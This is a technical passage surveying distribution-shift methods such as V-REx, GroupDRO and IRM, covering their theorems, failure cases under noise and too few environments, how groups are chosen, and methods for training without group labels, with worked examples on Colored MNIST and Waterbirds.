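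Starting the V-REx penalty too late also fails, because the differences in risk vanish once the network has memorised the training images. When Krueger and colleagues trained with ERM for long enough, the penalty became tiny even though it was not part of the objective.

They therefore propose switching the penalty on when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to grow, which requires no test data. On Colored MNIST, the best starting point coincided with the first signs of memorisation, but they formed the hypothesis by looking at those same runs and did not test it on another task. In practice, people often tune the starting point like any other setting. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which applied V-REx to predicting adverse events in intensive care, describes a penalty-free warm-up period of adjustable length.

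In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) measured how much the initial parameters affect test accuracy. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 53.1% from random initial parameters and 69.3% after a period of ERM training. They selected the penalty weight and stopping time on the test data in both cases, so V-REx did worse without ERM training even with the best available settings. Too much ERM training could also lower accuracy by more than 20% among the competitive methods they tested.

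In another experiment, networks started from the correct solution, learned from images without the colour cue. Further training with V-REx at the largest penalty weight tested moved them back towards using colour, as did training with five similar methods. The penalty was too strong for a network to learn at the start of training, but too weak to keep it at the correct solution later.

If the penalty begins in time, it can slow memorisation. Memorising images from one environment lowers the risk there but not in the others, so the weight on that environment falls and may turn negative. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) trained networks for 20,000 steps on a version of Colored MNIST with 25% of the labels wrong. ERM and GroupDRO eventually memorised many of the wrong labels, while V-REx and IRM largely did not. In a shorter run of 5,000 steps, GroupDRO's test accuracy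 was only slightly below V-REx's and clearly above ERM's. This result differs sharply from GroupDRO's 22.3% in the original experiment. Qiao and Low selected models using examples from the test distribution, which may explain part of the difference, since a network can reach a good solution during training before it reaches the one that minimises its objective.

The resistance to noise did not consistently help on photographs. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong and the four groups as environments, Qiao and Low measured a worst-group accuracy of 59.2% for V-REx and 61.4% for ERM. When they instead divided the data into two environments, each containing all four groups in different proportions, V-REx reached 66.6% and ERM 64.6%.

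Small batches also make the penalty noisy. Suppose two environments have equal true risks and the individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 64 examples per environment, the two estimated risks will typically differ by about 0.09 by chance. At $\beta=100$, this difference gives one environment a weight of −3.4 and the other 5.4, and the next batch may reverse them. The original Colored MNIST settings largely avoid this problem by using batches of 25,000 images, half of the training set, but batches that large are rarely practical for large networks.

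## When equal risk does and does not indicate a stable relationship

V-REx treats equal risk across environments as a sign that a model relies on a stable relationship between inputs and labels. This works in Colored MNIST because a model that predicts from shape has the same error rate in every environment, while one that predicts from colour does not. But risk also depends on how noisy the labels are and how hard the inputs are. When these differ between environments, a model can have unequal risks even if it uses only stable features, and equal risks even if it uses an unstable one.

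### What each method holds equal

V-REx is one of several methods that look for something constant across environments. The oldest of them, *invariant causal prediction*, comes from a 2016 paper by Peters and colleagues and tries to identify which inputs cause the label. Krueger and colleagues compare it with IRM and V-REx:

| Method | What must match across environments | Can label noise differ? |
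|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | The whole distribution of prediction errors | No |
| IRM | The best classifier for the chosen features | Yes |
| V-REx | The average loss | No |

Requiring environments to have the same average loss is weaker than requiring them to have the same distribution of errors. Suppose a model's errors are always 1 or −1 in one environment, while in another they are zero half the time and about 1.41 or −1.41 otherwise. The mean squared error is 1 in both, so V-REx applies no penalty, but invariant causal prediction would reject the model.

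IRM requires the best classifier, rather than the risk, to be the same in every environment. If a stable feature predicts the same average label everywhere but the labels are noisier in one environment, the best classifier stays the same but its risk changes. The ideal form of IRM would accept that feature, while V-REx would penalise it.

### Two theorems

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risk can be enough to identify the causes of the label. They make three assumptions:

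1. The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
2. The environments differ through *interventions* on the inputs, which change how the inputs arise but not how the label depends on its causes.
3. The lowest attainable loss is the same for every input, so no input has a noisier label than another.

The V-REx paper's first theorem applies to linear systems with normally distributed noise and squared-error loss. In these systems, a model with equal risk in every environment has the correct causal coefficients if the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a different value.

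To see why, suppose some of the model's coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, choose one, $X_j$, that does not influence any of the others, and let $d_j$ be the error in its coefficient. If an intervention sets $X_j$ to the value $x$, the risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d_jx+S)^2\big]=d_j^2x^2+2d_jx\,\mathbb{E}[S]+\mathbb{E}[S^2],$$

where $S$ is the rest of the prediction error and does not depend on $x$. This is a quadratic in $x$, so it can take the same value at no more than two points. Three different values of $x$ cannot all give the same risk unless $d_j=0$.

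For example, let the true relationship be $Y=2X$ plus noise with variance 1, and let the model predict $X$. In an environment where $X=x$, the model's squared-error risk is $x^2+1$. The risk is 2 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$, so comparing these two environments would not reveal the mistake, but at $x=2$ the risk is 5. The correct model has a risk of 1 in all three environments.

The theorem requires three environments per input, so a model with ten inputs needs 30. Each environment must also fix an input at a chosen value. An experimenter may be able to arrange this, but data collected from different hospitals or cameras will rarely meet this condition.

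The second theorem does not assume linearity and allows any predictor, but it requires equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs. It assumes a loss, such as cross-entropy, that only the true label probabilities minimise. The causal predictor then has the same risk in every environment, because it predicts those probabilities and labels are equally noisy at every input. Any other predictor differs from it at some input $x$, and has higher risk than the causal predictor under an intervention that always produces $x$.

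Krueger and colleagues offer this theorem only for insight, since it assumes infinitely many environments. It also gives no reason to prefer V-REx to GroupDRO, because the causal predictor also minimises the worst-case risk: it has the same risk in every environment, and every other predictor has a higher risk in at least one. V-REx can have an advantage only when the training environments leave out the extreme cases.

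### Hidden causes and changing label frequencies

The first assumption fails when the label depends on something missing from the data, such as economic conditions in the comparison of California and Puerto Rico. Suppose $Y=X+H$, where the hidden cause $H$ averages 0 in one environment and 1 in another, with the same variance in both. Predicting $X$ has a risk one unit higher in the second environment. Predicting $X+0.5$ equalises the risks, but it is a compromise between two different relationships.

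V-REx can work even when a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label. Krueger and colleagues tested it on synthetic linear tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed for IRM. On the tasks with such hidden variables, V-REx recovered the correct coefficients about as well as IRM, provided the label noise was constant. The theorems' assumptions are sufficient conditions, and V-REx can still work when some of them do not hold.

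The second assumption rules out environments that differ in how common each label is. Suppose a classifier has an average loss of $r_0$ on one class and $r_1$ on the other. If a share $q$ of the examples belongs to the second class, its risk is $(1-q)r_0+qr_1$. When only $q$ differs between environments, the risks are equal exactly when $r_0=r_1$. V-REx then equalises the losses of the two classes, as in the earlier example of costly and cheap items. That may be useful if the proportions will change again, but a classifier that relies on a spurious feature can have equal losses on the two classes as easily as one that relies on a stable feature.

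### Unequal noise

The noise assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice. Krueger and colleagues show what happens without it in a system of three variables, which is easiest to follow with every coefficient set to 1:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of the label, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the three noise terms are independent with variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. A model that predicts $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

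$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Suppose one variance is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and the others are always 1. To have equal risks, the model must make the factor in front of the changing variance zero. The table gives the lowest-risk model that does this, which V-REx approaches as $\beta$ grows:

| What changes | Condition for equal risks | V-REx's prediction | Risk in both environments |
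|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effect, $\sigma_2^2$ | $b=0$ | $X_1$ | 1 |
| Noise in the label, $\sigma_Y^2$ | $b=1$ | $X_2$ | 1 |
| Spread of the cause, $\sigma_1^2$ | $a+b=1$ | $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | 0.5 |

V-REx finds the causal model when the noise in the effect changes across training environments, but when the label noise changes, it predicts from the effect alone. ERM would use both variables and have risks of about 0.59 and 0.84 in the two training environments, both lower than the risk of V-REx. In a new environment where $\sigma_2^2$ rises to 9 and the label noise is 1, V-REx would have a risk of 9, compared with about 4.7 for ERM and 1 for the causal model.

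When only the spread of the cause changes, nothing in the training data shows that $X_2$ can become unreliable. The mixed model's errors have the same distribution in both environments, so even the stricter test of invariant causal prediction would not reject it. If $\sigma_2^2$ later rises to 9, the model's risk increases from 0.5 to 2.5.

The synthetic tasks produced the same failure. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients for a pair of tasks without hidden variables:

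| Noise that differs | Coefficients | IRM | V-REx | V-REx after subtracting label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| In the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| In the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| In the label | Effects | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.04 |

The last column shows the results of an attempted fix, in which Krueger and colleagues subtracted the variance of $Y$ in each environment from that environment's risk. This reduced the largest error but ruined the results on the tasks that V-REx had already solved. One likely reason is that the variance of $Y$ includes the part that the causes explain. If the spread of $X_1$ differs between environments, subtracting the variance of $Y$ makes the correct model's adjusted risks unequal. A model that always predicts zero, however, has an adjusted risk of zero in every environment.

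Noise can also differ between inputs instead of between environments. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 25% on blurred photographs and 5% on sharp ones. A model that achieves both will have an error rate of 9% in an environment where 80% of the photographs are sharp, and 21% in one where 20% are sharp. V-REx would penalize this difference, although the relationship between photographs and labels is the same in both environments.

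### Noise in the two-group example

GroupDRO is sensitive to noise too, but in a more limited way. In the earlier two-group example, with target 0 for group A and 1 for group B, GroupDRO selects a shared prediction of $t=0.5$, as does V-REx for any $\beta$. Now suppose that group B's labels are noisy, which adds an irreducible loss $c$ to its risk:

$$R_A=t^2,\qquad R_B=(1-t)^2+c.$$

The risks are equal at $t=(1+c)/2$. For $c=0.5$, this gives $t=0.75$, which both GroupDRO and V-REx with a very large $\beta$ select. Compared with $t=0.5$, group B's risk falls from 0.75 to 0.5625, and group A's rises from 0.25 to 0.5625.

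For $c=1.5$ the two methods separate:

| Method | Prediction $t$ | Risk on A | Risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| V-REx, very large $\beta$ | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 |

GroupDRO stops at $t=1$ because group B's risk cannot go any lower. This raises group A's loss by 0.75 and lowers group B's by 0.25, which may be a poor trade but does reduce the worst-group risk. V-REx continues past group B's target to $t=1.25$, where both groups have higher risk than under GroupDRO and the only gain is that their risks are equal.

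This doesn't require an extreme penalty. Setting the derivative of the V-REx objective to zero gives

$$t=\frac{2+\beta(1+c)}{4+2\beta}.$$

With $c=1.5$, $t$ passes 1 as soon as $\beta$ exceeds 4, and at $\beta=100$ it is already 1.24.

### Excess risk as a repair

A natural remedy is to compare each group with the best that any model could do on it. If $R_e^*$ is the lowest attainable risk on group $e$, the *excess risk* is $R_e(\theta)-R_e^*$, and the robust objective becomes

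$$\min_\theta\max_e\,\big[R_e(\theta)-R_e^*\big].$$

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) studied this approach as *minimax regret* optimisation, where regret means excess risk. In the two-group example, $R_A^*=0$ and $R_B^*=c$, so the noise cancels and the solution is $t=0.5$ for every $c$.

The guarantee also carries over to mixtures. For group weights $q_e$, the lowest attainable risk on the mixture is at least $\sum_e q_eR_e^*$, since one model cannot beat the best separate model on every group. Therefore

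$$\sum_e q_eR_e(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\sum_e q_eR_e(\theta')\;\le\;\sum_e q_e\big[R_e(\theta)-R_e^*\big]\;\le\;\max_e\big[R_e(\theta)-R_e^*\big].$$

A model with small excess risk on every group is close to the best attainable on every mixture of those groups. Its loss may still be high on a noisy group, so someone who cares about the loss itself might prefer ordinary GroupDRO.

However, $R_e^*$ is unknown. The direct way to estimate it is to train a separate reference model for each group, which adds one training run per group. The estimates are least accurate for the small groups that most need protection. A large network can fit a small group perfectly, which makes the estimate zero. Measuring the reference model's risk on new data avoids this, but a model trained on few examples will usually do worse than the best possible one. The estimate is then too high, and training gives that group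 too little weight.

Even a perfect reference model leaves sampling error. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 56 examples (the size of the smallest Waterbirds group) has a standard error of about 0.07. In the two-group example, underestimating $R_B^*$ raises $t$ by half the error, so an error of 0.2 would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6. Oren and colleagues used an estimate that takes less computation when they subtracted a measure of each topic's difficulty from its loss. Methods for choosing language-model training data also use excess loss.

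For V-REx the repair has a more basic problem, as Colored MNIST shows. The lowest attainable error rates in the two training environments are 0.2 and 0.1, and a classifier reaches them by following the colour. Colour thus has an excess error of zero in both environments, while shape has 0.05 in one and 0.15 in the other. A version of V-REx based on excess risk would therefore select colour.

V-REx must subtract the lowest risk attainable from stable features alone, but one can't calculate that risk without already knowing which features are stable. A spurious feature that is less reliable in one environment can produce exactly the same pair of risks as a stable feature with noisier labels there. Distinguishing the two requires information beyond the risks, such as IRM's comparison of the best classifiers or outside knowledge of the noise.

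### Too few environments

Equal risk can also mislead when a spurious feature is equally reliable in every training environment. If colour in Colored MNIST were wrong 15% of the time in both training environments, a classifier based on colour would have equal risk in both and a lower error rate than one based on shape, so V-REx would still use colour. With several spurious features, the risks can be equal even if each feature's reliability varies, because a model can combine features so that their changes cancel out.

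*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments are needed to prevent this in a simple model. The label is 1 or −1. Some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the averages of $d$ other features depend on both the label and the environment. All features have normally distributed noise, and each environment has unlimited data. The paper proves that, for linear models, IRM finds the best stable predictor only if there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, a predictor that uses unstable features usually satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower risk.

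Here is a small case with $d=2$, in which every feature has noise of variance 1 and the two labels are equally common. A stable feature $z$ has an average equal to the label. The averages of two unstable features, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are the label times these numbers:

| Environment | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_1+u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | −2 | 0 | −2 |

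Each unstable feature changes a lot between the two training environments, but their sum does not. A classifier that uses the sign of $z+u_1+u_2$ has an error rate of about 4% in both environments, compared with 16% for one that uses $z$ alone. Its risks are lower and equal across the two environments, so V-REx selects it at any $\beta$. Its error rate in the test environment is 72%. A third training environment where the unstable features have averages of 1 and 0 would reveal the problem, because their sum there is 1 instead of 2.

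Rosenfeld and colleagues state that all their results extend to similar objectives, including the penalty on the variance of risks. This is easy to confirm when the noise is equal. A linear classifier's risk then depends on the environment only through the average score, so the risks are equal only if the unstable part of the score has the same average in every environment. With $m$ environments, this gives $m-1$ equations for $d$ coefficients, so V-REx, like IRM, needs more than $d$ environments. Photographs may contain many unstable features, but benchmarks often have only a few environments.

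### Nonlinear models far from the training data

More environments may not be enough for a nonlinear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the centre of each training environment in the space of unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. They then construct a model that uses only stable features inside the balls and behaves like ERM outside them. With 100 unstable features and one choice of radius, this model differs from the best stable predictor on at most about four training examples in a million.

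The model's IRM penalty is therefore tiny. In this setting the best stable predictor has the same risk in every environment, so the V-REx penalty is tiny too. But in a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the model uses the unstable features. If the relationship between those features and the label has reversed strongly enough, the model's error rate can exceed 97%.

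This applies to both V-REx and IRM, since neither method measures behaviour on inputs absent from training. The theorem shows only that such a patchwork exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap. Success on Colored MNIST does not show that either method avoids such a patchwork, because the test images there show the same digits in the same two colours as the training images, and only the proportions change.

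### Which criticisms of IRM apply to V-REx

Kamath and colleagues mainly object to the practical version of IRM, which checks only the effect of rescaling the model's outputs. Some models that use spurious features pass this check but fail the ideal condition.

They demonstrate it in the simplified Colored MNIST, where shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, the loss is 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for ideal IRM, but 0.38 for practical IRM with the strongest possible penalty. Adding more training environments doesn't help as long as the colour error stays below about 28% in all of them.

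V-REx avoids this problem. As in the earlier version of the task, the lowest-risk model among those with equal training risks ignores colour, so V-REx approaches that model as $\beta$ grows. Its test loss here is 0.18.

One of their other examples favours V-REx. It has two features, each of which satisfies even the ideal IRM condition on its own. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while predicting from the second gives a loss of $0.47+0.09s$, where $s$ varies between environments from about −0.17 to 0.33. If $s$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, although its loss can rise to almost 0.50 elsewhere. If the training values are −0.15 and −0.05, V-REx would select the first of these two predictors once $\beta$ exceeds about 900.

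Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is fragile when it works from samples, and this problem does carry over to V-REx. They take three environments, in each of which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they change these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and make similarly small changes to the colour rates. The strict form of practical IRM then predicts zero for every input.

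As $\beta$ grows without limit, V-REx gives the same result, because no useful model has exactly equal risks any more. This is harmless at moderate values of $\beta$. Under squared loss, the always-zero model has a lower V-REx objective than the original shape-based one only when $\beta$ is above about 22,000. The result is still a reason to collect more data before strengthening the penalty.

Finally, they ask when a relationship that holds in the training environments must hold in the rest. If the environments vary continuously but otherwise arbitrarily, even infinitely many training environments don't guarantee this. If the variation is smoother, with probabilities that are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, two training environments are almost always enough for ideal IRM. They aren't generally enough for equal risk,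 because the risk can be the same in two environments and differ in others, as with the interventions at $x=1$ and $x=-1$.

### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

The analysis above concerns which model has the best objective value, often in the limit of an infinite penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study finite penalty strengths. They use the form of an objective to predict whether it can eliminate a model's reliance on a shortcut (a spurious feature) or only reduce it.

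Their basic model multiplies the shortcut by two parameters in a row, $w$ and $v$, as a very small network would, so the shortcut's coefficient is $k=wv$. Training minimises

$$-a\,wv+\frac{h}{2}(wv)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}(w^2+v^2)+\text{penalty}.$$

The first term rewards using the shortcut, and $a$ measures how well the shortcut predicts the label. The second term limits the size of the coefficient, and the third is an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$.

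When $w$ and $v$ are close to zero, the terms with the fewest factors dominate. The reward $a\,wv$ has two. A penalty proportional to $w^2$ also has two, so if it is strong enough it can stop the coefficient from growing at all. A penalty proportional to $(wv)^2$ has four and becomes negligible near zero, where it cannot compete with the reward. For penalties $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2$ and $\frac{\lambda_4}{2}(wv)^2$, the final coefficient is

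$$|k|=\frac{\max\big(|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2)},\,0\big)}{h+\lambda_4}.$$

With $a=0.5$, $h=2.25$ and $\mu=0.2$, which Wang and colleagues use in one of their experiments, the formula gives:

| Penalty strength | Coefficient with the $w^2$ penalty | Coefficient with the $(wv)^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

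V-REx belongs in the right-hand column as long as a model that ignores the shortcut has the same risk in every environment. If $a_e$ is the shortcut's reward in environment $e$, then near zero the variance of the risks is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(a_e)\,k^2$, which has four factors of $w$ and $v$. V-REx should therefore shrink the shortcut gradually but not eliminate it at any finite $\beta$.

If the risks without the shortcut are unequal, the variance gains the term $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_e^0,a_e)\,k$, where $R_e^0$ is the risk at $k=0$. This term is linear in $k$, so it can decide whether the model starts using the shortcut. Suppose $R_e^0$ is 0.5 in one environment and 1.0 in the other, and the shortcut's reward $a_e$ is 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. The covariance is 0.025, so a penalty strength of 10 on the variance raises the reward for starting to use the shortcut from 0.3, the average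 of the two rewards, to 0.8. The shortcut helps most where the risk is highest, so using it makes the risks more equal. This is a form of the noise problem in which the V-REx penalty actively encourages the shortcut.

GroupDRO changes only the weights on the environments, so the reward for the shortcut becomes a weighted average of the $a_e$. If $a_e$ is 0.3 in one environment and 0.7 in another, no weighting can bring the average below 0.3. With $\mu=0.2$, a reward of 0.3 still keeps the coefficient above zero. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that GroupDRO reduces reliance on a shortcut up to a point and then may plateau.

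Their experiments agree with both predictions. They trained the two-parameter model and small neural networks on synthetic data from four environments, with one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise features. As they increased V-REx's penalty, its reliance on the shortcut gradually declined. For GroupDRO, they varied how fast the group weights change, and its reliance on the shortcut levelled off above zero.

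They also built an image task with the same kind of noisy digit labels as Colored MNIST, but the shortcut was a bright patch in the corner whose link to the label reverses at test. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When all four environments contained the same digit images, V-REx with a penalty strength of 30,000 reduced the network's response to the patch to 0.6% of ERM's. Test AUC rose from 0.215 to 0.735, and digit recognition hardly changed.

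When each environment contained different images, matched for similarity, the results were much less clear. At a penalty strength of 1,000, V-REx still responded to the patch 8.8% as much as ERM did, and its test AUC was only 0.545, ranging from 0.505 to 0.637 across runs. GroupDRO still responded substantially to the patch at every setting tested.

The first version is unusually favourable to V-REx. Every training batch contained the same digits from each environment, so differences in risk came almost entirely from the patch. When the environments contain different images, some of the difference in risk comes from the digits, and the penalty can damage useful features by trying to remove that difference. The second version also had only a quarter as many training images per environment, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Real environments resemble the second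 version more than the first, since two hospitals, for example, photograph different tissue.

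## How groups are chosen and what happens when they are wrong

GroupDRO and V-REx both need training data that is already divided into groups. Whoever prepares the data chooses the groups, and that choice determines which shifts the methods can guard against.

| | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the test data | It is close to some mixture of the training groups | It differs from the training environments in the same direction as they differ from each other, possibly by more |
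| What the groups must do | Separate every kind of example that may become common | Vary how reliable the spurious feature is, while a stable predictor keeps about the same risk |
| Group labels in training | Required | Required |
| Group labels at test time | Not required | Not required |

A group such as "waterbirds on land" suits GroupDRO because such images may become common at test time. It suits V-REx less well because a group with a single label has a low risk whenever the model tends to predict that label, whatever features it uses. V-REx is better suited to environments such as hospitals, each of which contains all the labels.

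### Four ways to divide Waterbirds

Consider two simple classifiers for Waterbirds. One uses only the background, so it is wrong on the 240 training images where the background is misleading. The other uses only the bird and is wrong on 10% of every kind of image. The background classifier's error rate in each group depends on how one draws the groups:

| Division | Background classifier | Bird classifier | GroupDRO selects |
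|---|---|---|---|
| Label and background | 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% | 10% in each | Bird |
| Background only | 14.8% on water, 1.6% on land | 10% in each | Bird |
| Label only | 5.0% on landbirds, 5.0% on waterbirds | 10% in each | Background |
| Random halves | About 5.0% in each | About 10% in each | Background |

If these error rates are used as the risks, V-REx selects the bird classifier at any $\beta$ when the images are split into four groups. For V-REx to select it with only two groups, $\beta$ must exceed about 8 if the images are split by background and three million if they are split by label.

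Splitting the data into random halves gives both methods nothing to use, because every classifier has the same expected risk in each half. GroupDRO then has essentially the same objective as ERM, and V-REx can penalise only sampling noise. Dividing by label also fails, because it puts waterbirds on land in the same group as waterbirds on water. The background classifier classifies about 95% of waterbirds correctly, so its average risk in that group is low even though the classifier gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong.

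### Groups that mix the wrong examples

A group can hide a failing subgroup even when the groups clearly differ from each other. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with a label $Y$ and a spurious attribute $S$, each equal to 0 or 1. The two should be unrelated, but the training data link them. If both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, the groups contain:

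| | $S=0,\ Y=0$ | $S=0,\ Y=1$ | $S=1,\ Y=0$ | $S=1,\ Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The attribute equals the label in 75% of each group, and so in 75% of every mixture. Increasing the weight on group 2 gives more weight to examples with $S=1$ and $Y=0$, which contradict the shortcut, but also to examples with $S=0$ and $Y=0$, which support it. Negative weights don't help, since any weights that sum to one leave the agreement at 75%. V-REx doesn't penalize the shortcut either, because a classifier that copies $S$ has a 25% error rate in both groups.

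Zhou and colleagues propose weighting individual examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. On face photographs, sentence pairs and online comments, their method was more robust than ERM and GroupDRO under several ways of dividing the data. However, weighting individual examples can again favour outliers.

### Too many small groups

One could instead divide the data by every attribute that might matter. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, in a hair-colour task where gender is the spurious feature. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these make $2^6=64$ groups.

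With the inexact groups and a strong L2 penalty, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. It therefore kept about 84% of the improvement over ERM. This is encouraging for anyone who can name a rough substitute for the spurious feature, but it is only one test.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 7.8-point loss came from using lipstick as a substitute and how much from the number of groups. Small groups make the estimated risks noisier. The 1,387 blond men in the training set are spread over as many as 32 groups, an average of 43 each. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 43 images has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.01 for all 1,387. If 64 groups of 43 images each had the same true risk, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.18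 too high by chance, and GroupDRO would give extra weight to the group with that estimate.

### Errors in the group labels

Wrong group labels can undo GroupDRO's benefit entirely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares GroupDRO with true labels and with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This tool makes heat maps of the image regions that influence a network's predictions, and then looks for clusters of similar heat maps. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

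| Images | Spurious feature | Before GroupDRO | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | Background brightness | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, one rare group | Background brightness | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling faces | Watermark | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Tumour slides | Hospital's colour cast | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | Size | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

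On the squares, SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect and GroupDRO lost little performance. On the tumour slides, SpRAy put the wrong images in two of the four groups about a third of the time, and GroupDRO made the model worse.

The result for smiling faces is the opposite, even though only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. This probably doesn't mean that bad labels help, because each rare group had only two validation images, so choosing the best version of the model was close to guesswork.

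These five are also the cases where SpRAy worked well enough to use. It failed on the other four, and even when it worked, someone usually had to mark out the clusters by hand. In one failure, it grouped tumour slides by whether they contained a black bar instead of by colour cast. In another, it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

### Training without group labels

Labelling every training example with its group is expensive, so several methods replace the group labels with an assumption about which examples a model performs poorly on. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compares four of the methods below, and three of its results come from an earlier paper. The clustering result comes from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy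 of about 63% in both comparisons, and GroupDRO with all the training group labels reached 90.7%.

| Method | Assumption in place of training labels | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Labelled validation data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Neglected examples have the highest losses | 75.9% | Yes |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | A first model's errors are mostly in neglected groups | 86.7% | Yes |
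| Environment inference (EIIL) | A first model relies on the spurious feature | 78.7% | Yes |
| Clustering (GEORGE) | Groups form separate clusters in a network's features | 76.2% | No |
| Probabilistic groups (PG-DRO) | A small labelled sample is enough to recognise the spurious feature | 91.0% | Yes, for training too |

The figures are approximate. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% for EIIL, more than eight points above the figure in Ghosal and Li.

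**CVaR** minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples by repeatedly finding the examples with the highest losses and updating the model on those. No group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than these examples, so keeping their average loss low protects every such group without requiring group labels. To cover the smallest Waterbirds group, however, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1.2%, or 56 images, and the 56 images with the highest losses could easily be outliers.

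**JTT** trains a model with ERM for a short time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. Garg and colleagues give a formula for how many of these errors come from minority groups, meaning those where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Suppose the feature matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the data, and the first model follows the feature except in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The minority share of the errors is then

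$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\varepsilon=0.02$, minority groups account for 72% of the first model's errors, although they make up only 5% of the data. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.1, their share of the errors falls to 32%. The method therefore works best when the first model is consistently biased. A first model that trains for too long will also memorise the minority examples, so there will be few errors to collect.

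EIIL infers environments using a fixed model trained by ERM. It gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities until the model violates IRM's condition as strongly as possible. A robust or invariant method then trains on the resulting environments.

In Colored MNIST, the feature that robust training favours depends on the feature the first model used. If the first model uses only colour, the most extreme split separates images whose colour matches the label from images whose colour doesn't. A colour classifier has error rates of 0% and 100% in these two environments, while a shape classifier has 25% in both. GroupDRO fails with the original environments, but it would select shape with these. If the first model used only shape, the split would instead separate images by whether the digit's shape matches the label, and robust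 training would favour colour.

**Clustering** uses the features a network has learned. GEORGE trains a network with ERM, clusters its features to estimate subclasses of each label, and runs GroupDRO with the clusters as groups. GEORGE does poorly if the clusters follow some other difference between the images, as happened with SpRAy. On CelebA, Garg and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of only 53.7% for GEORGE, versus 40.3% for ERM.

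Clustering can also replace labels that already exist. Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* that the environments supplied with a dataset, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, may not be the most useful groups. Their method ignores those labels, clusters the features, trains with GroupDRO for a while, then forms new clusters from the updated features. It outperformed both ERM and GroupDRO with the original labels on all their benchmarks.

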